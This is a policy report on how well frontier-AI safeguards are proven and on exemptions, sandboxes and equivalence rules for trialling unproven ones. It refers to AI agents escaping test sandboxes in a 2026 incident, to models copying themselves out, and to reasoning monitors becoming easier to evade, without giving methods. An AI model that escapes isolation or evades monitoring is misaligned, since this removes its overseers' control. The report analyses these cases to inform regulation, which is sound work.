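Developers' adoption of a technique is a poor guide to how well it has been proven. Sandboxes are standard in tests of hacking ability, but the best evidence about their use with highly capable agents is a serious failure. OpenAI extended its reasoning monitor to customers while reporting that the method had become less reliable. The monitor can still be a sensible extra layer, but its wider use is not a sign of better evidence. By contrast, public results on filtering training data are promising, but they come from small models.

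Summaries of the International AI Safety Report 2026 give reason for caution about present safety techniques. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* notes that technical safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, especially for models with downloadable weights. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

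The grades below apply to particular uses. The acceptance column is a rough judgement because developers do not disclose their practices in a common format.

| Technique | Acceptance among developers | Best evidence | Who produced it | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Standard, but unevenly applied | Long record in other industries | Security specialists outside AI | Established against ordinary theft. Experimental against leading states, because no developer has published a realistic test |
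| Refusal training | Nearly universal | Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of attacks, depending on the subject | OpenAI | Established against casual misuse. Experimental against determined attackers, who still find ways around it |
| Classifiers | Common for closed models | About 1,700 hours of red-teaming; expert time per bypass | Anthropic; AI Security Institute | Established as a way to slow attackers. Experimental as a way to stop experts, who have broken every system the institute tested |
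| Filtering of training data | Partial, with few details public | Small models resisted extensive retraining | O'Brien and colleagues | Experimental, because nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model |
| Isolation of agents | Standard for tests of hacking ability | Investigations of the July 2026 incident | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Established for ordinary software. Experimental for agents skilled at hacking, because some escaped |
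| Monitoring of written reasoning | Growing | Tests of evasion and control on Astra | OpenAI; AI Security Institute | Experimental, because results worsened from one model to the next |
| Interpretability-based audits | Mostly research | Blind search for a planted objective; *AuditBench* | Anthropic and other researchers | Experimental, because the tests used planted behaviours |
| Mathematical guarantees | Almost none for whole models | Proofs about very small networks | Academic researchers | Experimental, because no proof covers a frontier model's behaviour |

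## Exemptions, trials and voluntary use of unproven measures

Most safeguards against determined attackers are still experimental, and nobody can learn how well they work in practice unless developers use them. A law can allow this use through an equivalence clause, a time-limited exemption or a regulatory sandbox, or it can leave developers free to do more than it requires. How much proof the law should demand depends mainly on whether the new measure adds to the required ones or replaces one of them.

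### Adding a measure or replacing one

Suppose a developer isolates its models in sandboxes, one of the security controls that the Code of Practice lists, and also runs a program that monitors their written reasoning. If the monitor misses an escape attempt, the sandbox may still stop it, and the public is no worse off than without the monitor, so there is little reason to make the developer ask for permission to use it. But if the developer wants to replace the sandbox with the monitor, a single miss could let the model out. The developer should then have to show that the monitor contains the models at least as well as the sandbox does.

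EU environmental law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, relies on "best available techniques", where "best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. In the current version (European Union, 2024), authorities base a factory's emission limits on what those techniques achieve, but they may not prescribe a technique. An operator therefore needs an exemption to test new equipment only if emissions might exceed the limits during the test.

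An extra measure can still do harm. A monitor that stores users' conversations creates new data for thieves to steal, and staff who trust it may check other alarms less carefully. A developer might also call its monitor an extra precaution but rely on it when deciding that a model is safe enough to release. The monitor then replaces some other protection, such as a stricter filter or a later release, and deserves as much scrutiny as a formal substitute.

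The table compares the terms on which developers and manufacturers can use unproven measures.

| Scheme | Who decides | What the company must show | Longest period | Reports | If the measure fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute security control, EU Code | The company, with later review by the AI Office | The substitute achieves the listed control's objective | No limit | Justification in the model report | The company must restore acceptable risk and report serious incidents |
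| New safety feature, US vehicle law | The vehicle safety agency, NHTSA | The feature protects at least as well as the standard | 2 years, renewable | Sales figures on renewal, and whatever else NHTSA requires | NHTSA can change or end the exemption |
| Emerging technique, EU emissions law | The authority that issues the permit | The technique could match or beat existing ones | 30 months in total | Accidents and breaches, immediately | The operator stops the test or meets the normal limits |
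| AI Act regulatory sandbox | A national authority | A test plan that the authority accepts | Set in the plan | Exit report | The authority can suspend the test |
| SANDBOX Act (US bill) | Federal agencies and a White House office | Benefits outweigh risks | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Harmful incidents within 72 hours | The government can withdraw the waiver |
| Company framework | The company | Nothing in advance | Until the company changes it | Mostly what the company chooses to publish | Depends on what the company promised |

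### Equivalence clauses in the EU Code

Under Measure 6.2 of the European Commission's text, a signatory can replace a listed security control without seeking approval, for example because the control does not suit its computer systems. The signatory justifies the change in its model report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore review the substitute only after it has been protecting the unreleased model for months.

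The substitute has to achieve the listed control's objective, but it may not have to work as well as the control itself. Some objectives call for "prevention", for example of unauthorised access to stored weights, while others call only for "reduction of the risk". The risk that models copy themselves out of the company's systems falls in the second group, and the listed control for it is a sandbox. On a literal reading, a reasoning monitor that reduced this risk slightly would achieve the objective, even if a sandbox reduced it far more. The company's wider security goal limits this loophole by requiring its controls together to stop the attackers the company has named. Even so, the AI Office would be wise to ask for a direct comparison with the sandbox.

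Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a record of why they chose a particular method, for safety mitigations as well as security mitigations. A signatory can compile its reasons when the AI Office asks for them, which saves work but makes it easier to revise the reasoning afterwards to look better.

Recital (f) encourages substitutes more generally. If a provider can show that a more efficient method is at least as safe or secure as the usual one, the recital treats the method as advancing the state of the art, which in the Code means the forefront of research, and as worth considering for wider adoption. The recital doesn't specify who should consider it, and the evidence may be in a confidential report. One possible forum is the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the taskforce as a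 way to apply the Code coherently. The recital probably matters less for safety mitigations than for security controls, because the Code requires no particular safety mitigation for a company to replace.

The Code sets no expiry date for a substitute. If the substitute stops working, the company must update its model report and bring the risk back to an acceptable level, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. If someone steals the weights, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Its final report must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed or that the attacker bypassed.

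Another part of the Code is clearer about what happens when a claim of equivalence no longer holds. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of ability, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk scenario or have a known feature that would materially increase the risk. If the earlier model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference model or carry out everything it skipped. A similar deadline for substitute security controls would make it harder for a company to keep using a control after the evidence for it had weakened.

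### Testing whether a substitute is as good

The better the required measure is, the more testing a substitute needs. If a new filter stops every attack in a test, dividing three by the number of independent attacks gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate. About 300 attacks without a success would therefore support a claim that the new filter is no worse than one that misses one attack in 100. If the old filter misses only one attack in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000.

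A developer can learn more by running both filters on the same requests before it removes the old one. Suppose that over a month the old filter catches 400 genuine attacks, the new filter catches 380, and 350 of these are caught by both. Although the totals are similar, the new filter missed 50 attacks that the old one caught and caught only 30 that the old one missed. The developer might do best to keep both. If running both costs too much, the developer could train the new filter on the 50 attacks it missed and repeat the trial.

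Neither filter's total includes attacks that both missed, so the developer would still need red-teaming. It could then use both the filter totals and the red-teaming results in a safety case for the replacement. Running the filters side by side also lets the developer find out whether the replacement works without weakening protection during the test.

### Field trials of vehicle safety features

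American vehicle law has a formal procedure for selling a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a safety standard. The rules, in eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, are known as Part 555. A manufacturer can apply on several grounds, including financial hardship, but the most relevant here is that an exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or evaluate one in the field. The procedure is as follows:

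1. The manufacturer submits research and test results to establish that the feature is new and protects people at least as well as the standard does.
2. It explains how an exemption would help, and whether it will afterwards meet the standard, seek another exemption or ask the agency to add the feature to the standard.
3. NHTSA publishes the application for comment, then publishes its decision with reasons.
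4. If NHTSA agrees, the manufacturer can sell up to 2,500 exempted vehicles in the United States in any 12 months, for up to two years. Each vehicle must carry a label listing the standards from which it is exempt.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) confirms the cap and the two-year period. Only the hardship exemption can last three years, and it is open only to manufacturers that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year.

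The cap limits the harm from a bad feature, but it also limits what researchers can learn. If 2,500 cars each travel 12,000 miles in a year, they cover 30 million miles. American roads have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a typical fleet of this size would average fewer than one death a year. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have roughly an even chance of having none. Researchers could detect a change in ordinary collisions with a trial this size, but to detect a change in deaths they would need something closer to the 500,000 cars that the Secretary of Transportation proposed for his airbag demonstration in 1976.

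Part 555 itself requires little reporting from the field. A manufacturer that wants a renewal must state how many exempted vehicles it has sold, but NHTSA has to set any further reporting duties in the terms of each exemption. The 2026 guidance describes a more active approach for new technologies, in which NHTSA can issue and publish an "operational authorization" that sets where and how a company may use its vehicles, then update it as the technology develops. The company can start under narrow conditions and ask for wider ones later.

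In July 2026, NHTSA applied this approach to an exemption for Zoox, a robotaxi company. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Earlier that month, NHTSA had warned driverless-car developers that their vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. An agency that can change operating conditions quickly is better placed to handle such problems than one that must wait two years for a renewal.

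### Testing emerging techniques in industry

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive has a separate category for new methods, called "emerging techniques". These are novel techniques that, if commercially developed, could protect health and the environment better than existing best available techniques, or equally well at a lower cost. A technique can therefore qualify based on its potential, without an operator having to prove that it already performs as well as the alternatives.

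A national or local authority can relax a factory's normal limits while the operator tests such a technique. The test can last no more than 30 months in total, up from nine months in the 2010 version of the directive. When the period set in the permit ends, the operator must either stop using the technique or bring emissions within the range that best available techniques achieve. The authority cannot let a test make the air or water worse than local environmental quality standards allow.

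The operator must tell the authority immediately about any accident that significantly affects health or the environment, and about any breach of the permit. If a breach poses an immediate danger to health, the relevant part of the factory must shut down until the operator has fixed the problem.

The directive also provides a way for experimental techniques to become requirements. The European Commission runs a centre that collects information on new techniques, assesses how developed they are and how well they perform, and publishes its findings. The Commission must take those findings into account when it revises the reference documents on best available techniques. If those documents describe what an emerging technique can achieve, an authority can give a factory six years instead of the usual four to reach that level. AI law has no close equivalent, so a successful trial by one developer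 may never influence what regulators expect of other developers.

Part 555 requires evidence of equal protection before the trial starts, whereas the directive allows weaker protection during the trial and requires results at the end. The directive's approach is reasonable for a factory that emits somewhat more sulphur dioxide for two years, because the harm is limited and the authority can measure it. It would be a poor way to test a replacement for a safeguard on a frontier AI model, because a thief who copies the weights during the trial still has them when it ends.

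### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme for testing a product or method under agreed conditions. It is unrelated to the isolated computer environments that engineers also call sandboxes. Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act cover these schemes and real-world testing. Each EU country must set up at least one sandbox, alone or with others. The deadline was August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved it to August 2027.

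A company applies to its national authority and agrees a plan for a limited period of development or testing before its AI system goes on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use this report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. If the authority finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, it can suspend the test. The company remains liable for any harm to other people, but it does not face administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

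Companies can also test some high-risk AI systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need approval for a test plan, the informed consent of the people taking part, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Tests can normally last up to six months, and can be extended once for up to another six. Consent works for a trial of recruitment software, where the people at risk are the applicants, but not for a safeguard against biological weapons, where the potential victims are the general public.

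These schemes do not fit frontier AI well. They cover AI systems, such as a chatbot or a medical program, while the Code's safety duties apply to the underlying models. The AI Office enforces those duties, so a national sandbox probably could not excuse a developer from them. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments included an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, which would be better suited to testing a safeguard for a general-purpose model.

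A few regulatory sandboxes and similar pilots have tested safety measures instead of ordinary products:

- Britain's data protection regulator worked with Yoti, a company that estimates people's ages from their faces, on extending its method to younger children. Websites can use such estimates to keep children away from adult material.
- Britain's medicines regulator included a tool from the company Newton's Tree in its AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. The tool watches AI products in hospitals for signs that their performance is getting worse.
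- Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched companies that were using generative AI with specialist testing firms in 2025. One of its lessons was that testers can use language models to grade results, but need skill and human checks to do so reliably.

None of these dealt with a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. The Singapore pilot, however, comes closest to what AI regulators need because it examined the tests themselves.

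The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go further than the EU scheme. Companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or modified for an AI product. They could renew a two-year waiver up to four times, for a total of 10 years. Applicants would have to identify the risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them, which is a weaker requirement than showing equal safety. Because there are so few binding federal rules on frontier AI, the bill would mostly affect other fields, such as medicine and transport. It would do little to help developers try new safeguards, since federal law rarely prevents them from doing so.

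### Voluntary use

Developers already use most experimental AI safeguards voluntarily. They can add a reasoning monitor or an interpretability tool without permission, as long as they follow other laws, such as privacy law. A regulator's concern is whether this use produces evidence that others can check.

Developers say what they intend to do mainly in their company safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separately lists what the company will do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that a company cannot achieve some protections alone. Security against the most capable states, for example, may need government help. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

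The separation helps legislators distinguish measures that a developer considers practical today from those it would support only as a general rule. It also lets a company recommend a strict measure without having to try it. Such a recommendation is evidence of what the company accepts in principle, but not of whether the measure works.

The policy also introduced a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances. The goals are not firm commitments, so a company can include an ambitious experimental measure without breaking a promise if the measure fails. California's fines, by contrast, give companies a reason to leave uncertain measures out of their frameworks. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting developers mark a measure as a trial. Developers would have to report the result but would face no penalty for a failure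 they reported honestly.

The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, concerns how companies organise safety work. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could confirm that a company uses an experimental safeguard, but outsiders would learn how well it worked only if the auditor measured this and the company published the findings.

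Voluntary use has produced some good evidence, such as Anthropic's public challenge to its classifiers and OpenAI's unflattering results for its reasoning monitor on Astra. But each company chose what to test and when to publish, and a company whose trial went badly could leave it unreported. Regulators would learn more if developers described each trial in advance, including the result that would count as failure, and gave an outside evaluator access to the records. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

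### Whether exemptions become loopholes

Critics argue that temporary exemptions tend to become permanent and spread from one company to a whole industry. A recent dispute over driverless trucks gives them some support. American rules require the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to put out warning triangles within 10 minutes, which a truck without a driver cannot do. In 2023, the trucking company Aurora and the driverless-car company Waymo asked to use warning beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, refused in December 2024 because the request "lacks necessary monitoring controls to ensure highway safety", according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

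According to *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026), Aurora sued, and in October 2025 it said it would drop the case after the government had granted a three-month waiver. The government extended the waiver several times, and in October 2026 FMCSA replaced it with a five-year exemption that other driverless trucking companies can also use. They must notify the agency first and report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been.

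An association of independent truck drivers called this a "corporate carve-out" and pointed out that beacons may not help if the truck is on its side or the lights fail. FMCSA replied that triangles fail too, because drivers misplace them or passing vehicles knock them over, and that it had no data suggesting beacons fail more often. The drivers have the stronger argument, because a lack of evidence that a substitute is worse does not prove that it is as good. The crash reports may settle the question, but only if the agency also has comparable figures for trucks that use triangles.

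Supporters of exemptions can reply that whether an exemption becomes a loophole depends on its conditions. FMCSA refused the earlier request for lack of monitoring, and its exemption now includes crash reporting. NHTSA says its vehicle exemptions are not "intended to allow indefinite non-compliance for large numbers of vehicles". Under Part 555, applications are public, any interested person can petition to end an exemption, and NHTSA can end one that no longer serves the public interest. The EU's 30-month limit is even stricter because it covers the test's total length.

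These protections have gaps. A manufacturer that applies to renew a Part 555 exemption at least 60 days before it ends can keep using it until NHTSA decides, however long that takes. Mondaq reports that the Secretary of Transportation asked Congress in July 2026 to lift "restrictive deployment caps" on driverless vehicles, although he also wanted compulsory safety management systems and data sharing.

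The substitution rule in the EU Code is easier to abuse than these schemes. It sets no expiry date and requires no prior approval or public notice, so it relies heavily on the AI Office to read each justification critically. The AI Office could set a review date for each substitute and, even if the details have to stay secret, publish how many it had accepted and for which objectives.

A cap on numbers would also protect the public less in AI than it does on the roads. The harm from a faulty brake grows roughly with the number of cars that have it, so a cap of 2,500 cars limits the harm. A cap of 2,500 users would similarly limit the damage from a filter that misses fraud. It would protect much less against a catastrophic attack, because one capable user could be enough to carry it out. For safeguards against that kind of risk, a more useful condition would be to keep the required measure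 running until an independent evaluator has compared it with its replacement.

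## Whether to require measures before they are proven

A developer needs an exemption only if the law requires something, so legislators first have to decide how much proof a measure needs before they make it compulsory. They may want proof that the danger is real, for example that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or proof that the measure reduces the danger. Someone can be sure of the danger and still doubt that a particular filter reduces it. Most of the published dispute is about the danger, but a list of compulsory safeguards depends on both kinds of proof.

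### Waiting for evidence

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Its main condition is that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements.

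Anthropic at first reasoned similarly. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It feared that early legislation would create pointless compliance work and miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws that would supply the evidence for stricter ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the worry was reasonable. A law drafted in 2023 might well have covered chatbots that answer dangerous questions and left out agents that break out of a test environment.

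Mistakes in a mandate can also be expensive and last a long time. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that special quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel. Some of that spending improves safety, but a builder must pay all of it until somebody changes the rules.

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any bill. It recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It accepts evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as from harm that has already happened, since people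 can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

A study of marginal risk can show legislators that they need a safeguard, but not which safeguard works. Waiting helps them find that out only if somebody uses the time to test safeguards and publishes the results.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence policymakers are waiting for is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than others. And a run of successes can hide the risk of a rare failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

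"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules that produce it. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. It says limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that the same lack of evidence makes process rules more urgent. It proposes 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, external risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

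The best argument for requiring measures before they are proven is that, without a duty to document risks, some of the evidence legislators are waiting for will never exist. Lawyers commonly warn engineers not to record a possible defect in an email, because an opposing lawyer could use it in court.

This argument supports compulsory tests and reports better than compulsory safeguards. Casper and colleagues would have developers document their security measures and any shutdown procedures, but would not tell them which to adopt. Only one of the 15 proposals, labelling AI-generated content, involves particular techniques. A duty to run a reasoning monitor would count as process regulation by their definition, since it governs how a developer works. But a monitor that failed could give false reassurance, unlike a registration form.

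The California Report offers a historical argument for acting early. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s, while the internet was still a small government project. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its designers had built many weaknesses into it, and fixing them had become much harder. Bommasani and colleagues think policymakers now have a similar chance to act early on AI. They are unsure whether the most extreme predictions of risk are right, but say that if they are, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious.

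Histories like this one, or the tobacco industry's, which both works use, involve warnings that proved correct. A fair sample would include early mandates that failed. In the 1974 model year, for example, American regulators had carmakers fit most new cars with a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Many drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement before the end of 1974.

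The EU Code of Practice has a more formal basis for early action. In recital (g) of the European Commission's text, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. On that basis, companies should take account of where current trends in adoption and research are leading when they identify risks. This lowers the proof needed to treat a danger as real, but not the proof needed to rely on a safeguard.

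EU courts have let regulators act on unproven risks, within limits. In 2002, they rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it made human infections harder to treat. The judges accepted incomplete evidence but held that a purely hypothetical risk could not justify a ban. Under guidance that the Commission issued in 2000, precautionary measures should also be proportionate and open to review as the science improves.

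If the antibiotic was dangerous, removing it from feed would remove that danger. Requiring an AI safeguard is different because the danger may be real and the safeguard may still be useless. Precaution is therefore a stronger argument for restricting a hazardous model than for requiring an unproven safeguard to control it.

### Withholding release until there is proof

Measure 4.2 of the Code applies precaution to the model itself. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, signatories must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole risk assessment before proceeding.

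If legislators doubt that reasoning monitors work, they will probably leave them off a list of compulsory measures, and a developer can then release its model without one. Under Measure 4.2, the same doubt is a reason to hold back any model whose safety depends on a monitor. Legislators don't have to decide whether monitors work in general, because each developer has to justify its own reliance on one.

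The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its own assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. For instance, if its last three monitors all performed worse than it predicted, it should expect the fourth to do so too and set the margin accordingly.

The rule's main weakness is that a company that sets itself lax criteria for acceptable risk can satisfy it with little proof. Under a very strict reading, a company could not proceed without complete proof, which it might never obtain, because developers learn whether a safeguard works on a more capable model partly by building and using that model. Releasing the model in stages, first to vetted users, eases this difficulty for common misuse but not for a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

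The draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October 2026 would put the burden of proof on the government instead. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and a federal court in Washington would decide it. If the evidence about a safeguard was inconclusive, the developer would have to stop under Measure 4.2 but could continue under the draft bill.

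Representative Casar and Senator Sanders propose a ban on superintelligent AI, which would go further than the Code. The best argument for it is that nobody can supply the proof that Measure 4.2 requires. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, expect case-by-case regulation to fail because scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. In their view, companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A ban avoids this because it does not depend on any safeguard working.

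But officials would still have to recognise a superintelligent model, preferably before a company finished training it, and by the critics' own argument they probably could not do so reliably. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The ban would also have to be enforced in other countries, and it would mean losing whatever benefits such systems could bring. The bill's temporary pause in advanced development postpones the original problem, because Congress would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough to end the pause.

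### Objections to any mandate

President Trump has rejected the premise that AI is dangerous enough to need such rules. Truthout quotes one post where he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and another where he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration has also made an economic argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at such an early stage, and a January 2025 executive order made American dominance in AI a national goal.

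The claim of a hoax is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that developers can lose control of agents, though not that AI could destroy the world. Relying on the president's judgement also gives developers no fixed standard to build to, and the requirements could change at the next election, as they did for carbon capture. The economic argument is stronger, but it depends on the measure. The United States is unlikely to lose its lead because of a filter that adds about 1% to computing costs, but it might if it paused development for several years.

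The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, makes the clearest economic case for waiting in its comments to the White House science office. It argues that while nobody knows how AI will develop, regulators who wait keep the option of writing a better rule later, and can enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products in the meantime. It calls this "strategic forbearance" and stresses that regulators should use the time to gather information.

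ICLE's main example is commercial spaceflight. In 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing most rules to protect the people on board unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and get their consent. ICLE credits this approach with helping to create an industry that now has reusable rockets, and with giving the agency enough flight data to write rules based on evidence.

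The example gives opponents of AI mandates only limited support. The bar applied only to rules protecting people who had chosen to fly. The agency kept its power to license launches and protect the general public, who had not agreed to any risk. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk either. Congress originally set the waiting period to end in 2012 but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. Industries that benefit from a delay have good reason to seek extensions.

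Companies may also say that a measure is impossible. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, publicly criticised SB 1047, partly for its "technically infeasible requirements". Legislators should take such claims seriously but ask for details. The bill's shutdown duty, for example, covered only copies that the developer controlled.

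### A worked comparison

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a measure works, *b* the harm it avoids if it works, *c* its cost, and *d* the harm from false reassurance if it fails. On average, the measure is worth requiring if:

*p* × *b* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *b* is 100 and *c* is 10. The left side is then 30. If *d* is 20, the right side is 10 + 0.7 × 20, or 24, so legislators should require the measure. If *d* is 40, the right side is 38, so they should not. The answer changes when *d* reaches about 28.6.

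A measure that will probably fail can therefore still be worth requiring, which supports those who want to act early. But the result depends heavily on false reassurance, which is very hard to quantify, though legislators can partly control it. If they required developers to run a monitor but did not let them count it as a reason to release a model, fewer people would depend on it, and *d* might fall from 40 to 20. That would be enough to make the same unproven monitor worth requiring.

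The formula's most important omission is the value of waiting to learn. Suppose the benefits and costs are spread evenly over ten years, and a one-year trial would show for certain whether the measure works. Legislators could require the measure permanently, wait for the trial's result, or require the measure at once and withdraw it after a year if it failed. The table gives the average net benefit of each choice.

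| Choice | *d* = 20 | *d* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Require it for all ten years, whatever happens | 6 | −8 |
| Hold a one-year trial, then require it only if it works | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Require it now and withdraw it after a year if it fails | 24.9 | 23.5 |

The 24.3 in the second row is a 0.3 chance of nine useful years, each worth 10 in avoided harm minus 1 in cost. The third row adds the result of the first year, a gain of 0.6 or a loss of 0.8. In this example, the outcome depends little on whether legislators act now or wait, and much more on whether they can drop a failed measure, because a permanent mandate continues to cost money and mislead people for nine more years.

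Urgency would change the result. If half of the avoidable harm and half of the false reassurance fell in the first year, and *d* was 20, acting at once would be worth 19.3 and waiting 12.3. The example also makes an optimistic assumption about how much can be learned in a year. A year may be enough to assess a filter against fraud, but not a safeguard against attacks that may never happen.

The formula also simplifies how safeguards work. Most work only partly and against only some attackers, so a single chance of success describes them crudely. That chance can also fall as attackers adapt or models change, as it apparently has for reasoning monitors. Averaging makes a 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives equivalent to the certain loss of 100, although many people would pay more to avoid the larger disaster. The formula also leaves out who bears the costs and whether an unpopular mandate would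 turn the public against better ones. The developer's own staff are often best placed to estimate *p*, but their employer may have to pay *c*.

### Moving from principles to rules

Legislators can avoid some of these guesses by making a duty more specific as the evidence improves, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. The duty might begin as a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and later become a rule, such as that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording rather than the purpose. For example, a developer that used another AI model instead of people to rate answers might break the fine-tuning rule, even if its model refused harmful requests just as well.

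They base their advice on seven assumptions and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if these are wrong:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
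- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what regulators expect.

Whether some of these assumptions hold depends on the measure. Access controls on stored weights, for example, are not new, so there is less reason to leave them as a principle. The assumptions about incentives and expertise also create a tension, because regulators who know too little to write rules may also know too little to challenge a developer that interprets a principle in its own favour. Without close supervision, a principle is not much stricter than a voluntary promise. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up regulators' skills urgently and have regulators and third parties supervise developers closely.

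A legislator could decide when to turn a principle into a rule by using the criteria from vehicle and pollution law: evidence from use, a repeatable test, and a reasonable cost for the whole industry. For example, a law might require developers to protect models robustly against biological misuse. The regulator could first ask each developer to explain its protection. Once several outside evaluators could measure, with similar results, how long experts need to bypass a safeguard, the regulator could set a minimum number of hours. Developers would still choose their own safeguards, and the regulator could raise the minimum as defences improved.

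### Duties that start on a condition

A law can also include a duty that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate about AI regulation, propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty would begin only once AI tools had reduced the cost of complying below a preset level. They expect such tools to test models, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. This would especially help small companies, which cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over large sales.

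Their trigger addresses a measure's cost, not whether it works. In the worked comparison, it reduces only *c*. With *d* at 40, the cost would have to fall from 10 to less than 2 before the mandate was worthwhile, and with *d* at 50 even a free measure would fail the test. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* acknowledges that some costs may not fall much. A program can cheaply write a report on a safeguard, but a safeguard that makes the model slower or less useful will still do so.

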